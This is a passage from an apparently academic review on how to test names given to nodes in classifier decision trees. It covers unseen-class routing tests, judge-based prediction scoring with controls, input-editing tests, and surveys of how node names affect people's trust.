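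Random choices at the node would score about 50%. The photographs go straight to the node, so mistakes higher in the tree do not lower the score. Testing how well the name describes the tree as a whole would require starting the photographs at the root and counting those that never reach the node.

### Scores for broad and narrow names

Wan and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that the root of their WideResNet's CIFAR-10 tree separates animals from vehicles. The root sent CIFAR-100 photographs of unseen classes of animals and vehicles to the expected child 80% to 95% of the time.

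A second experiment used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the tree supervision loss, and took its test photographs from TinyImageNet. The experiment also tested an ordinary ResNet18. Because that network has no nodes, it was scored on whether its final prediction belonged to the right group. For example, its prediction for a photograph of a turtle counted as correct if it was any of the CIFAR-10 animals.

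| Hypothesis | Test classes | Ordinary network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rather than vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental rather than vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore rather than ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle rather than craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The tree scored at least 8 points higher in every row, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the loss making the network better at broad distinctions. The first row is the best evidence for this, because animals and vehicles make up all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The lower rows may overstate the tree's advantage. At the node for carnivores and ungulates, the tree only has to choose between two groups, while the ordinary network can also answer "frog" or "truck", which presumably counts as wrong. Random guessing would score 50% for the tree but only 20% for the ordinary network, since each group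 contains two of the ten classes (cat and dog for carnivores, deer and horse for ungulates). A fairer comparison would limit the ordinary network to those four classes.

For judging the names, the tree's own scores matter more than its lead. The node named "carnivore rather than ungulate" misclassified nearly a third of the photographs. The one named "placental rather than vertebrate" did little better than chance, but the two names overlap. Even if "vertebrate" means only the other vertebrates, we can't tell from its probable leaves, bird and frog, where a fish should go. A low score shows that a node doesn't follow its name, but not what it follows instead.

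Some of the TinyImageNet classes may not have been new to the model. Wan and colleagues give dog as an example of a class they relabelled as "animal", and dog is one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has separate classes for dog breeds such as golden retriever, but a model trained on CIFAR-10 has already seen dogs. If these breeds were among the 71 classes, they probably raised the score.

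### Seashores and teddy bears

Wan and colleagues also traced the paths of all the photographs in a class through a CIFAR-10 tree. Horses, a class from the training data, overwhelmingly followed the path to the horse leaf. Among classes the model had not seen, 88% of seashores went to the group they call "vehicle with blue context", and 90% of teddy bears went to "animal". The most common leaf for teddy bears was dog, which received 30% of them.

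A seashore is neither an animal nor a vehicle, so it can't count for or against the hypothesis "animal rather than vehicle". The seashore result suggests that a ship's usual background is enough to favour the vehicle side, but it doesn't show whether the node also responds to the ship itself. Photographs of ships in dry dock would help to answer that question.

Wan and colleagues describe the teddy bear result as generalisation to stuffed animals, but whether it is a success depends on the node's name. If "animal" means a living animal, the node misclassified 90% of the teddy bears. If the name were "furry" or "shaped like an animal", the same photographs would support the name. Fur coats and bronze statues of horses could help to choose between those two names, because each has only one of the two properties.

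### Looking at the nearest images first

Before collecting test classes, one can look at the photographs that best match a node. Wan and colleagues did this for the "animal" and "motor vehicle" nodes of two ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with the tree supervision loss and one without. They averaged the weight vectors of each node's leaves to get the node's vector, then searched ImageNet for the photographs whose feature vectors were most similar to it. Many of the photographs showed things that neither network had learned to classify.

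The closest matches for the network trained with the loss included aquatic animals and trains, neither of which is in CIFAR-10. Most matches for the ordinary network resembled existing classes such as dogs, cars and boats. This suggests that the first network's nodes had a broader meaning, but Wan and colleagues present the comparison only as qualitative evidence.

The method is a quick way to think of alternatives to a name. If every animal near the "animal" vector were standing on grass, for example, "grassy background" would be worth testing. But the closest matches show only where the node's own score is high, and its sibling may score even higher for the same photographs. Searching with the difference between the two nodes' vectors would find the photographs for which one node most outscores the other. It would also be worth viewing photographs for which the two scores are almost equal,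 because these are the most likely to be sorted differently under rival names.

### Test classes must separate rival names

A high score supports a name only if rival names would have scored lower. The invented counts below show how a poor choice of test classes can hide this difference. The node's children are named "animal" and "vehicle", and the test uses 100 photographs from each of four groups.

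| Group | Sent to "animal" | Sent to "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 95 | 5 |
| Water animals | 30 | 70 |
| Land vehicles | 20 | 80 |
| Boats | 5 | 95 |

Suppose the tester had collected only photographs of land animals and boats. "Animal rather than vehicle" would predict the correct child for 95 photographs in each group and score 95%. "Land rather than water" would also score 95%, because the two names predict the same child for each photograph.

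With all four groups, "animal rather than vehicle" is right for 95 + 30 + 80 + 95 = 300 of the 400 photographs, or 75%. "Land rather than water" is right for 95 + 70 + 20 + 95 = 280, or 70%, so neither name now looks good. Water animals and land vehicles lower both scores because they break the usual pairing of animals with land and vehicles with water.

The separate counts also suggest a better name. On land, 95 animals and 20 vehicles go to the first child, a difference of 75 photographs, compared with only 25 in water. So the node responds to animals mainly when they are on land. The name "land animal rather than anything else" is correct for 95 + 70 + 80 + 95 = 340 photographs, or 85%.

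That 85% is not yet a fair score, because we chose the name after seeing the counts. The fourth step of Wan and colleagues' method carries the same risk, because the tester keeps trying hypotheses until one scores well. If each wrong name independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. The tester should therefore set some classes aside and use them only to test the final name.

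Kroeger and Bindschaedler's photographs with coloured patches show the same problem in a real network. The two main cluster paths held 9,150 photographs. "Cat rather than dog" correctly describes 99.0% of them, and "red patch rather than blue patch" describes 99.9%. Fewer than 100 photographs showed an animal with the other animal's colour, and nearly all of these were on the path that matched their patch colour. A third path held 847 photographs with a mixture of patch colours, 416 of cats and 431 of dogs.

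### Sheep, wolves and zebras

The node "Domesticated" in the CIFAR-10 tree of Wang and Paschke contains cat, dog and horse, while bird, deer and frog are elsewhere under "Animal". We would learn little from testing the name with donkeys and sparrows, because "domesticated" and the rival name "shaped like a cat, dog or horse" predict the same routing for both. Donkeys are domesticated and shaped like horses, while sparrows are wild and shaped like birds.

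Wolves separate the two names, as shown earlier, and so do zebras, which are wild but look like horses. Sheep are also useful because they are domesticated but look about as much like deer as like horses. The last column of this table gives invented counts of how many photographs out of 100 might reach the node.

| Class | Prediction from "domesticated" | Prediction from the rival | Reached the node |
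|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | this node | unclear | 60 |
| Wolf | elsewhere | this node | 90 |
| Zebra | elsewhere | this node | 85 |

With these results, "domesticated" would be correct for 60 sheep, 10 wolves and 15 zebras, or 28% of the photographs. The rival gives no clear prediction for sheep, but it would be correct for 87.5% of the wolves and zebras. If instead most of the sheep and few of the wolves and zebras had reached the node, the name would have passed a serious test. Even then, the node might respond to fences and barns, so the test should include photographs of sheep on open hillsides and zebras in zoos.

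Wang and Paschke built their tree on CLIP, whose training images came from the web and almost certainly included wolves and zebras. These animals would therefore be unseen by the tree but not by the network that supplies its features. The test would still show how the node routes them, but it would be weaker evidence of how the whole system handles something unfamiliar.

### Choosing and counting the test classes

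The person who picks the test classes can influence the score without meaning to. For example, most people asked for unseen vehicles would think of buses and vans before hovercraft. It is safer to use every class the name covers in a second dataset, and to decide which doubtful classes count before running any photographs through the node.

The relative size of the groups also affects the score. If 60 of the 71 classes in the first TinyImageNet test were animals, a node that sent everything to "animal" would score 84.5%, well above the 74.79% the tree achieved. Averaging the accuracies for the two groups avoids this problem, because the same node would score 100% on animals, 0% on vehicles and 50% overall.

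Averaging the two shares does not correct for an imbalance within each group. Suppose the invented test of land and water had 300 land animals and 300 boats but only 50 water animals and 50 land vehicles, and the node routed each kind at the same rates as before. "Animal rather than vehicle" would then score 89% and "land rather than water" 88%. Both names would look much better, although the node had not changed. Reporting the result for each class separately makes this visible.

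The tree's score of 77.78% is also uncertain because the sample is small. TinyImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so the nine classes of motor vehicles and craft would provide 450 photographs, and the score would mean 350 were correct. If every photograph counts as independent evidence, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. But the tree tends to send photographs of one class down the same branch, and the name is supposed to hold for untested classes too. If the scores of the nine classes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 15 points. Adding classes would reduce that margin much more than adding photographs of the same nine.

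### Recent tests with a given hierarchy

Recent studies that use unseen classes mostly start from a hierarchy whose names are already fixed, and measure how well a model follows it. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a unicycle. The car's classifier was trained on bicycles, mopeds and electric scooters but not unicycles, so the most useful answer would be "slow-moving vehicle". The method adds a child to each internal node for things that belong to that node's group but to none of its known classes. The paper measures errors by the number of steps in the tree between the predicted node and the correct one.

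*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) also aims to assign unfamiliar inputs to the most suitable internal node. *Arbor* (2026) reports how often a model gives the correct broader group for photographs of new kinds of car, bird and aircraft, and for new classes from CIFAR-100. For a known class, it treats the broader group as coarse but not wrong. A name like "object" is never wrong about a photograph of an object, so a test of node names needs to guard against such safe answers. The contrast in the four-step test does this because A and B have to predict different children.

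An unseen class that goes to the wrong place counts against the model in these studies, but against the name in a test of a node name. The hierarchy can also be at fault. Wallin and colleagues found that a hierarchy derived from WordNet placed computer keyboards nine steps from laptops, so they rearranged parts of it by visual similarity before running their experiments.

Manogaran and colleagues left four bird species out of training and tested whether their model placed photographs of each one correctly in an evolutionary tree of 190 species, down to the level just above the leaves. Their model placed 53.33%, 53.33%, 96.67% and 70.00% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10.55%, 10.22%, 49.2% and 44.9% for an earlier method. This test is harder than the test of a single node because every choice along the path has to be right. They also removed the backgrounds from the photographs,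 which rules out habitat as an explanation. But the samples may have been small. Their model's percentages would fit 30 photographs per species, in which case 53.33% means 16 correct, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 70%.

A node normally has to choose a child for every input, but Schwalbe and colleagues' method stops at a node if the photograph is not similar enough to any of its children. The cut-off for each node is the similarity level that 99% of training photographs reach. If the tree has no leaf for coaches, for example, a photograph of a coach should stop at "vehicle", while a seashore might stop at the root. Added to the four-step test, this rule could separate photographs that fit "vehicle" from those that go there only because the node above had to choose a child. But the researchers measured its effect only on known classes, where it brought predictions closer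 to the last correct node on the larger datasets and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

### When there are no suitable new classes

Some classifiers already cover every class in their field. A network that grades tumours on a four-point scale has no fifth grade to test, and a rare disease may have too few images. A second collection of medical images may come from a different scanner, so a low score could reflect the scanner instead of the name. Wang and Paschke warn that CLIP matches images to phrases less reliably for medical and satellite images, so names may most need testing in the same fields where test classes are scarce.

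One option is to leave some classes out of training, as Wallin and colleagues and Manogaran and colleagues did. This guarantees unseen classes from the same source as the rest of the data. But it also produces a different network, whose tree may group the classes differently. Without horses, the node over cat, dog and horse could become a node over cat and dog, and a naming model might call it "pets". Testing that name on horses would give little evidence about the name "domesticated" in the original tree. The approach makes more sense for a classifier with hundreds of classes, where leaving out a few is less likely to change the groups. One can compare the two trees to check.

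When a model has seen every class in its field, a neighbouring field can sometimes supply new ones. Suppose the tree of a handwritten-digit classifier has a node over 0, 6, 8 and 9 named "contains a closed loop". There are no unseen digits to test the name on, but handwritten letters could be used instead. A capital A has a closed loop made of straight lines, while a C is curved but open, so these two letters would also separate "contains a closed loop" from the rival name "rounded".

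## Testing a name by prediction and by changing the input

One can also test a name without collecting new classes, by using it to predict where the node will send an example. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees a held-out example and the names of the node's two children, and predicts which child the example will go to. The tester then compares these predictions with the actual routing. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement doesn't apply here, because the judge never has to say whether a name seems right.

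### Scoring the predictions

Researchers already score names in this way for features inside language models. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, describe a recipe for features found by a sparse autoencoder:

1. Collect some texts that activate the feature and an equal number that do not.
2. Show both sets to a language model and ask what concept is present in the first and absent from the second. The answer becomes the feature's name.
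3. Collect two fresh sets of equal size, chosen in the same way.
4. Ask the language model whether the name applies to each fresh text, and compare its answers with the feature's real activity.

For a node, "activates the feature" becomes "goes to this child", and the other set contains inputs that go to the sibling. Suppose the judge sees 50 photographs of each kind, with these invented results:

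| | Judge predicts this child | Judge predicts the sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Went to this child | 45 | 5 |
| Went to the sibling | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 85 out of 100. Precision is the share of photographs predicted for this child that really went there, 45 out of 55 or 82%. Recall is the share of photographs that went there for which the judge predicted it, 45 out of 50 or 90%. Low precision suggests that the name is too broad, and low recall that it is too narrow. The F1 score combines the two:

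F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86.

A judge who answered "this child" every time would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so the F1 score to beat is 0.67. F1 also depends on which child counts as the positive answer, and the same table gives 0.84 for the sibling. Accuracy on equal sets avoids both problems and suits a node, which sends each input to one child or the other.

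Testing on equal sets can also understate how often the name would mislead someone in practice. If only 100 of every 1,000 photographs went to this child, the same judge would correctly predict 90 of them but would also wrongly predict this child for 180 of the other 900, so precision would fall to 33%.

Small samples make the scores coarse. Sawmya and colleagues tested each name on only five texts that activated the feature and five that did not, and kept names with an F1 above 0.9. A name could pass only if the language model applied it to all five active texts and to no more than one of the others. A name that lets the model classify 80% of texts of each kind correctly would still pass about 24% of the time. The names that passed include "Natural Phenomena and Processes", with a score of 0.91, and "Social Dynamics and Influence", with 1.00. Broad names like these can do well when the inactive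 texts come from unrelated subjects. Comparing a node with its sibling is a harder test, because their classes are often similar.

### Why ordinary photographs flatter a name

Suppose a node sends 95% of test photographs to the child that contains their true class, and each child's name is true of every class under it and of none under the other child. A judge who recognises the objects will use the names to pick the child that contains the true class, and will correctly predict where the node sends the photograph 95% of the time. Every pair of names that fits the classes in this way gets the same score, whatever cue the node uses, so the score measures the tree's accuracy.

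Only the 5% of photographs that the node sends the wrong way are informative. In an invented example, a node has airplane and bird under one child and ship and truck under the other. The tester compares two names for the first child, "winged things" and "seen against the sky".

| | Photographs | Predicted correctly by "winged things" | Predicted correctly by "seen against the sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
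| Routed to the right child | 950 | 950 | 930 |
| Routed to the wrong child | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 970 |

Overall, the names score 95% and 97%, but "winged things" fails on all 50 misrouted photographs, while the rival name correctly predicts 40 of them, such as ships under a large sky. Giving the misrouted photographs and the rest equal weight produces scores of 50% and 89%. The scores differ only because of the 60 photographs for which one name is right and the other wrong, so the tester should look for more such photographs before enlarging the test set in general.

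In the hair classifier that Kroeger and Bindschaedler studied, most photographs on the path with warm, earthy backgrounds showed women, and the network predicted "blond" for all of them, although several had the true label "brown hair". Kroeger and Bindschaedler think the background colour and the person's gender probably outweighed the hair. A reader given the name "blond hair" would not have predicted those errors, but a reader given a name that mentioned warm backgrounds might have.

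Some errors may instead come from the labels. Another "blond" path held only eight photographs, and four of them counted as mistakes, although all eight people had very light brown hair in the same style. A tester should therefore inspect the misrouted photographs before treating them as evidence. The tester should also report the score on these photographs separately, because a sample chosen for its errors is weak evidence about everyday use.

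### Controls for the prediction test

A judge can score well without getting any help from the name. Three further runs with the same photographs show whether that has happened.

| Control | What the judge sees | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Each child's name attached to the other child | A judge who relies on the names should fall from 85% to about 15% |
| Shuffled tree | Names that the same naming model wrote for randomly formed groups | These names should predict their own tree's routing much less well |
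| Bare leaf list | The class names under each child, without any node names | The node names should do better than this |

The last control, the list of class names, is the hardest to beat. A name written from the class names alone adds no information about the network. If "domesticated" scores 85% and "cat, dog, horse" scores 88%, the name has lost information, though it may still be useful because it is shorter. A name based on photographs could do better than the list, since it might mention things the class names leave out, such as the sky or a sofa.

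The shuffled tree needs to route photographs accurately, or its names will score badly just because of routing errors. Wang and Paschke's random tree for CIFAR-10 would be accurate enough. Comparing the scores on misrouted photographs would be especially useful, because names that only identify the leaves don't raise the score on those photographs in either tree.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran a similar control on groups of features inside Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, sorted the features into groups using a short description of each feature. They compared these groups with groups made by people and with random groups, using 15 prompts that people had already analysed. A language model wrote a description of every group, including the random ones. A judge then saw the description with ten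 texts and had to pick the five that had activated a feature in the group, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Random groups | Groups made by people | Groups made by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 72.0% | 70.9% |

The low scores for random groups show that a fluent description isn't enough to pass this test. In a second test, the judge had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, its own groups scored 93.4% and the human ones 66.6%. The comparison favors GPT-5 mini's groups because it had formed them by reading those same descriptions, whereas the people may have grouped features for other reasons.

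### When the judge thinks like the naming model

Sawmya and colleagues used the same language model to write the names and to check them. This can raise the score in two ways. The judge may ignore the name and guess the routing from its own idea of how classifiers group things, a problem that the swapped names would reveal. It may also read a vague name as the naming model intended it. If the model associates "domesticated" with cats, dogs and horses, the judge can recover the leaf list from the name and predict that a sheep will go elsewhere. A human reader would predict the opposite, so the name would score well but mislead the people it was written for.

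The table above shows a faint hint of such a bias. GPT-5 mini scored its own groups 1.4 percentage points above the human groups, while the other two judges scored them 0.6 and 1.1 points below. Patel and colleagues conclude that judge bias did not significantly affect their results, and with 15 prompts these differences could easily be due to chance. Repeating a test with judges from other companies is an easy precaution, but language models learn from much of the same text, so people should also make some of the predictions.

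Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise the same concern in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of methods for describing the parts of language models. In the most widely used test, a language model reads a description of a neuron and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the predicting model's own skill at spotting patterns. In the project that introduced the test, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

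### Generated names against human ones

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* used human judges and a form of swapped names to test Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts for labelling a language model's training text. Language models tagged millions of passages, a clustering program grouped the tags, and a language model read 50 to 100 tags from each group to name it. The researchers worried that the naming model might have given fluent names to patterns that no person would recognise.

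For each concept, they listed the words most strongly associated with it. A word's score, its lift, is

P(word | concept) / P(word),

so a word that makes up 0.2% of the text about a concept and 0.001% of all text has a lift of 200. In the first phase, nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts, without seeing Atlas's names. They wrote their own names and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. They considered 55% of the lists they rated recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent or noisy.

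In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the word list for each of 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library-style classification | 2.08 |
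| A deliberately generic phrase | 1.62 |

The language model's names received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the human names. In direct comparisons, a generated name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). Raters gave low ratings to names borrowed from other concepts, so they were not simply rewarding good phrasing.

The comparison was slightly uneven, because the language model had read tags from the passages while the people had only the word lists. The result still makes it hard to argue that human names would be safer for a tree's nodes. But the ratings measure only how plausible the names are. To learn about a classifier from a similar study of its node names, researchers would have to use predictions instead of ratings.

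### Red patches and blue patches

A name can predict a node's decisions correctly even if the node is responding to a cue that usually accompanies the named property. Changing either the cue or the property while leaving the other alone separates the two. Kroeger and Bindschaedler's experiment with coloured patches shows how large the difference can be.

In one experiment, each cat photograph from CIFAR-10 had a 90% chance of getting a red square, and each dog photograph had a 90% chance of getting a blue one. Randomising the squares' colours in the test photographs cut the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%.

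Cluster paths revealed the reason. The two main paths divided their photographs almost perfectly by colour, and a third path held a mixture of colours (see the counts given earlier). Kroeger and Bindschaedler had sorted the activations of four layers into two, two, two and three clusters. They allowed a third cluster in the last layer because, when they tried different numbers of clusters, they kept finding a region that fitted neither "cat with red" nor "dog with blue".

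These counts suggest that the network needed little information about the animals themselves to classify the photographs. A rule that labelled every photograph on the blue path "dog" and every one on the red path "cat", and chose at random on the third, would have been right for about 95% of the photographs, barely below the network's 96.5%. When the colours became random, the purity of the paths (the share of photographs that belong to the most common class on their path) fell from 0.96 to 0.54.

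Two other kinds of analysis gave the same result. For each test photograph, Kroeger and Bindschaedler found the 75 training photographs with the most similar activations at each layer. If the test photograph had a red square, more than 90% of these neighbours did too, even after the colours had become random. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also used four methods that estimate which pixels affected a prediction. All four highlighted red and blue squares and mostly ignored the animal, but for green and cyan squares the highlighting was scattered across the picture.

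This network can be treated as the smallest possible tree, with a root and two children named "cat" and "dog". Both names pass a check against the leaves, because they are the leaves' own class names. They also pass a prediction test on ordinary photographs, where a judge who recognises the animals would be right 96.5% of the time. With random colours, the same judge would be right only 54% of the time. The names "red patch" and "blue patch" would do much better on photographs with random colours.

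With an ordinary classifier, nobody has planted the cue, so someone has to suspect it before they can test for it. Rival names for a node are useful even if they turn out to be wrong, because the tester can use each one to choose what to change in the input.

### Editing the named property

The same idea works on single photographs. To test whether a node responds to a property, the tester can proceed as follows:

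1. Take photographs that the node sends to the named child.
2. Edit each one to remove the property, for example by replacing the water around a ship with a car park.
3. Make a second copy with an edit of similar size that leaves the property alone, such as changing the colour of the sky.
4. Send all three versions through the node and compare the probabilities.

In the four-class example from the start, the photograph with the feature vector (0.8, 0.3) had a probability of 0.61 of going to the dog and cat node. Suppose that node is named "furry", and that smoothing away the fur changes the vector to (0.4, 0.5). The inner product with the difference between the two nodes, (0.80, −0.70), falls from 0.43 to −0.03. The probability drops to 0.49, and hard routing now sends the photograph to the truck and ship node. If the comparison edit changes the vector to (0.7, 0.3), the probability drops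 only to 0.59. Smoothing away the fur therefore lowers the probability by about 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the unrelated edit.

One photograph is weak evidence, so the tester would average the drop over many photographs and count how often the routing changes. It also helps to add the property to photographs that normally go to the sibling node. If removing water stops ships from reaching "aquatic" but adding water to pictures of trucks has no effect, the node probably responds to water only in combination with something else.

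Edits can also mislead. A clumsy edit may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the blurred edges. Removing one property often removes another. For example, painting out a dog's collar may also cover part of its neck. The comparison edit catches only some of these problems.

Some names describe a property that can't be edited directly. In a photograph of a horse, we can remove the fence, the saddle or the stable, but not the fact that the horse is domesticated. If those edits change which branch the image takes, "with fences and saddles" is a better name than "domesticated". If none of them does, the node is probably responding to the animal's shape, and "domesticated" is true of the leaves but doesn't describe what the node responds to.

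### Changing the network's internal state

Feldhus and Kopf consider causal tests the most rigorous way to evaluate a description, but they find that most automated scores still measure only correlation. The causal tests in their survey mainly change the network. A researcher activates a feature and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts, for instance, whether a particular word becomes more likely. Feldhus and Kopf also recommend stress tests with adversarial or unfamiliar inputs.

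Patel and colleagues made such a change for prompts that need two steps. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method found a group of features for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 prompts like this one. Switching off such a group made the correct answer less probable, and doubling the group's activity made the answer more probable.

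Switching off the groups shows that they matter to the answer, which a correlation could not show. It is weaker evidence that each group has the right name, since switching off any important group might disrupt the answer in a similar way. A stronger test would be to activate the group named "California" instead and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento.

Most classifier trees don't allow a test that intervenes on a node directly, because no component of the network corresponds to a node. In a model that predicts through its tree, one could force a node to choose the other child, but that would only show which classes lie beneath that child. A node's name is a claim about what makes the node choose one child over the other, so testing it requires changing the input.

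### Rewording inputs without leaving the group

Some systems change the inputs and still don't test what causes the grouping. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, in *Explainable Mapper*, built a tool for exploring the vectors that a language model gives to words in their contexts. The tool arranges the vectors in a graph, where each node is a cluster of similar vectors and an edge joins two clusters that overlap. One language-model agent explains what the words in a cluster have in common, and a second agent verifies the explanation:

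1. It writes five variants of each sentence in the cluster, by rephrasing the sentence or changing one word, but always keeps the word under study.
2. It computes the new vectors and selects one variant of each sentence that still belongs to the cluster. A variant belongs if its average distance to the cluster's vectors is smaller than the average distance among those vectors.
3. It writes a new explanation from the selected variants.
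4. It measures how similar the two explanations are, by comparing their sentence embeddings.

Yan and colleagues take a high similarity as a sign that the explanation is robust and more likely to be faithful. It does show that the explanation doesn't depend on the exact wording of the examples. But the second step discards every variant that left the cluster, and those variants could show what the cluster depends on. Suppose the explanation is "words in legal texts", but the cluster depends on the words starting a sentence. The agent would drop variants that move the word to the end, because they would leave the cluster. The remaining variants would still be legal texts with the word at the start of a sentence, so the second explanation would match the first.

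A small change would turn this into a causal test. The agent could rewrite the sentences so that they are no longer legal texts, keep every variant, and count how many leave the cluster. For a classifier, the equivalent is to keep the edited photographs that take the other branch at the node and examine what changed in them.

### Rerunning the naming

A tester can also repeat the naming without changing the inputs, for example by listing the class names in the prompt in a different order. The order carries no information about the node. If "cat, dog, horse" produces "domesticated" and "horse, cat, dog" produces "four-legged mammals", the difference comes from the prompt or from chance. Feldhus and Kopf report that generated descriptions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the language model that writes them. In the pizzeria experiment of Gutierrez and colleagues, even identical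 prompts produced different names.

A thorough check would run the original prompt several times to see how much the names vary by chance, then change the order of the leaves, then change the naming model. For a tree with 999 internal nodes, testing five orders with two naming models would take 9,990 requests if each request names one node. Checking only the nodes near the root, since every input passes through some of them, and the nodes whose names people intend to rely on may be enough.

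The better way to compare names is to ask a judge to predict the routing from each one and count how often the predictions differ. Comparing them word by word would be a mistake, because "vehicles" and "means of transport" differ in wording but lead to the same predictions, whereas "contains water" and "contains no water" share most of their words but lead to opposite ones.

Disagreement puts a limit on how accurate the names can be. At a node with two children, if two names predict different children for an input, exactly one of them is right. If they differ on a share d of the inputs, their average accuracy can be at most

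1 − d/2.

Two names that disagree on 20% of photographs can have an average accuracy of at most 90%. A reader who has no reason to prefer either name and picks one at random can't expect to do better than that.

Agreement between names does not guarantee that they are accurate. With d = 0, the formula allows an accuracy of 100% but also 0%, because two names can lead to the same mistakes. For example, the two networks described earlier have the same node over airplane and bird, but one responds to wings and the other to sky. Ten naming models that read the class names in every possible order might all give the name "winged things" for both networks, which would be perfectly reliable naming but wrong about the second network.

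Such agreement is likely because different language models have learned the same common knowledge about airplanes and birds. Vague names also tend to be stable. A naming model that called every group of animals "animals" would pass any consistency test, and Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write overly broad descriptions.

Disagreements between runs may be the most useful result of rerunning the naming. If one run produces "winged things" and another "things seen in the sky", the tester can look for photographs that fit one name but not the other, such as a bird on a lawn or an airplane in a hangar.

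## How names affect people's trust in the model

People use node names to help decide whether to believe a prediction, and a name can sway them even if no one has tested the name. Wan and colleagues ran three surveys on this, using trees for CIFAR-10 with names from WordNet. They compared a named path, such as "Animal, Mammal, Cat", with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a network's prediction.

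### Spotting a mistake

In the first survey, each person saw three pictures, two that the model had classified correctly and one that it had got wrong. They had to pick out the mistake. Some people saw saliency maps and class probabilities. Others saw the path through the tree with a probability for each step, such as "Animal (90%) → Mammal (95%)", but without the final class. Wan and colleagues collected 600 responses for each kind of explanation. People found the mistake in 237 responses with the named path and in 87 with the saliency maps.

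Random guessing would have found the mistake about 200 times, so people shown the named path did only about six percentage points better than chance (39.5% against 33.3%). Wan and colleagues describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement because they compare it with saliency maps, which scored 14.5%. That score is too far below chance to be bad luck. Either the maps steered people away from the misclassified picture, or some responses did not pick a picture at all. Saliency maps were also a weak baseline for this task, because they usually highlight the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong.

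Respondents could not see some of the mistakes in the path, because the survey hid the last choice between two leaves, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur. If the same was true of the survey's pictures, 222 responses were about such errors, and respondents would have got about 74 of them right by guessing. That leaves 163 correct answers out of the other 378, or 43%, for mistakes that the path could reveal.

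A name can help readers spot a wrong prediction even if it isn't faithful to what the node responds to. If the path for a picture of a truck begins with "animal", and every leaf under that node is an animal, the reader can see that the model has gone wrong, whether the node responds to fur, legs or grass. The probabilities could also have helped, since a step with 55% looks more doubtful than one with 95%, even to a reader who ignores the names.

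### Siding with the tree on blurred pictures

For the second survey, Wan and colleagues blurred the pictures so heavily that people without help classified only 163 of 600 correctly (27.2%). They then showed people the blurred picture with two predictions, one from an ordinary network with its saliency map and one from the tree with its named path. The two models always disagreed. The tree was right for 30% of the pictures, the network for another 30%, and neither for the other 40%.

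| Response | Number out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tree | 312 | 52% |
| Agreed with the network | 167 | 28% |
| Agreed with neither | 119 | 20% |

The two models were equally accurate, so accuracy gave people no reason to prefer the tree. People sided with the tree in 312 responses, but the tree was right only 180 times across all responses, so people must have accepted a wrong prediction in at least 132 of the 312 (42%).

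People still did not follow the models blindly. With the predictions to help them, they classified 255 pictures correctly, or 42.5%. If those who rejected both predictions did as well as people without help, they gave about 32 of the correct answers. The other 223 would then have come from the 479 responses that followed a model, making those responses right about 47% of the time. Choosing between the models at random would have been right 30% of the time. The totals don't show whether the names helped people choose or they relied on what they could make out in the picture.

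The third survey presented the two explanations as the work of two experts and asked people which expert they trusted, if either. The two models made the same prediction for every picture. Of the 374 people who chose one of the experts, 65.9% preferred the named path. The figure was 73.5% on pictures that both models misclassified. These percentages leave out everyone who answered "neither", so they don't show how many people trusted a wrong prediction. The preference may have been stronger on misclassified pictures because saliency maps look worse when the network is wrong.

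### Help or persuasion

More trust is an improvement only if trust rises and falls with accuracy. Wan and colleagues interpret the second and third surveys as evidence that their trees improve trust, but in the second survey people sided with the tree far more often than it was right. The first survey supports a more favorable interpretation, in which names give people something to check.

Both readings can be true, because the surveys gave people different chances to check the names. In the first, people could compare "animal" with a clear picture. In the second, they could barely see the picture, so a sensible-sounding path may have persuaded them because they had little to check it against. This is only a guess, since the surveys also differed in other ways. For example, only the second showed the final class.

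The surveys don't show how much the names themselves contributed, because nobody saw the same path with wrong names, meaningless names or no names. The paths also differed from the saliency maps they were compared with in several other ways, including using words instead of highlighted pixels and several steps instead of one. The names came from WordNet, and names from a language model might persuade people more, since raters have found that such names fit better than human ones.

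### Explanations written by language models

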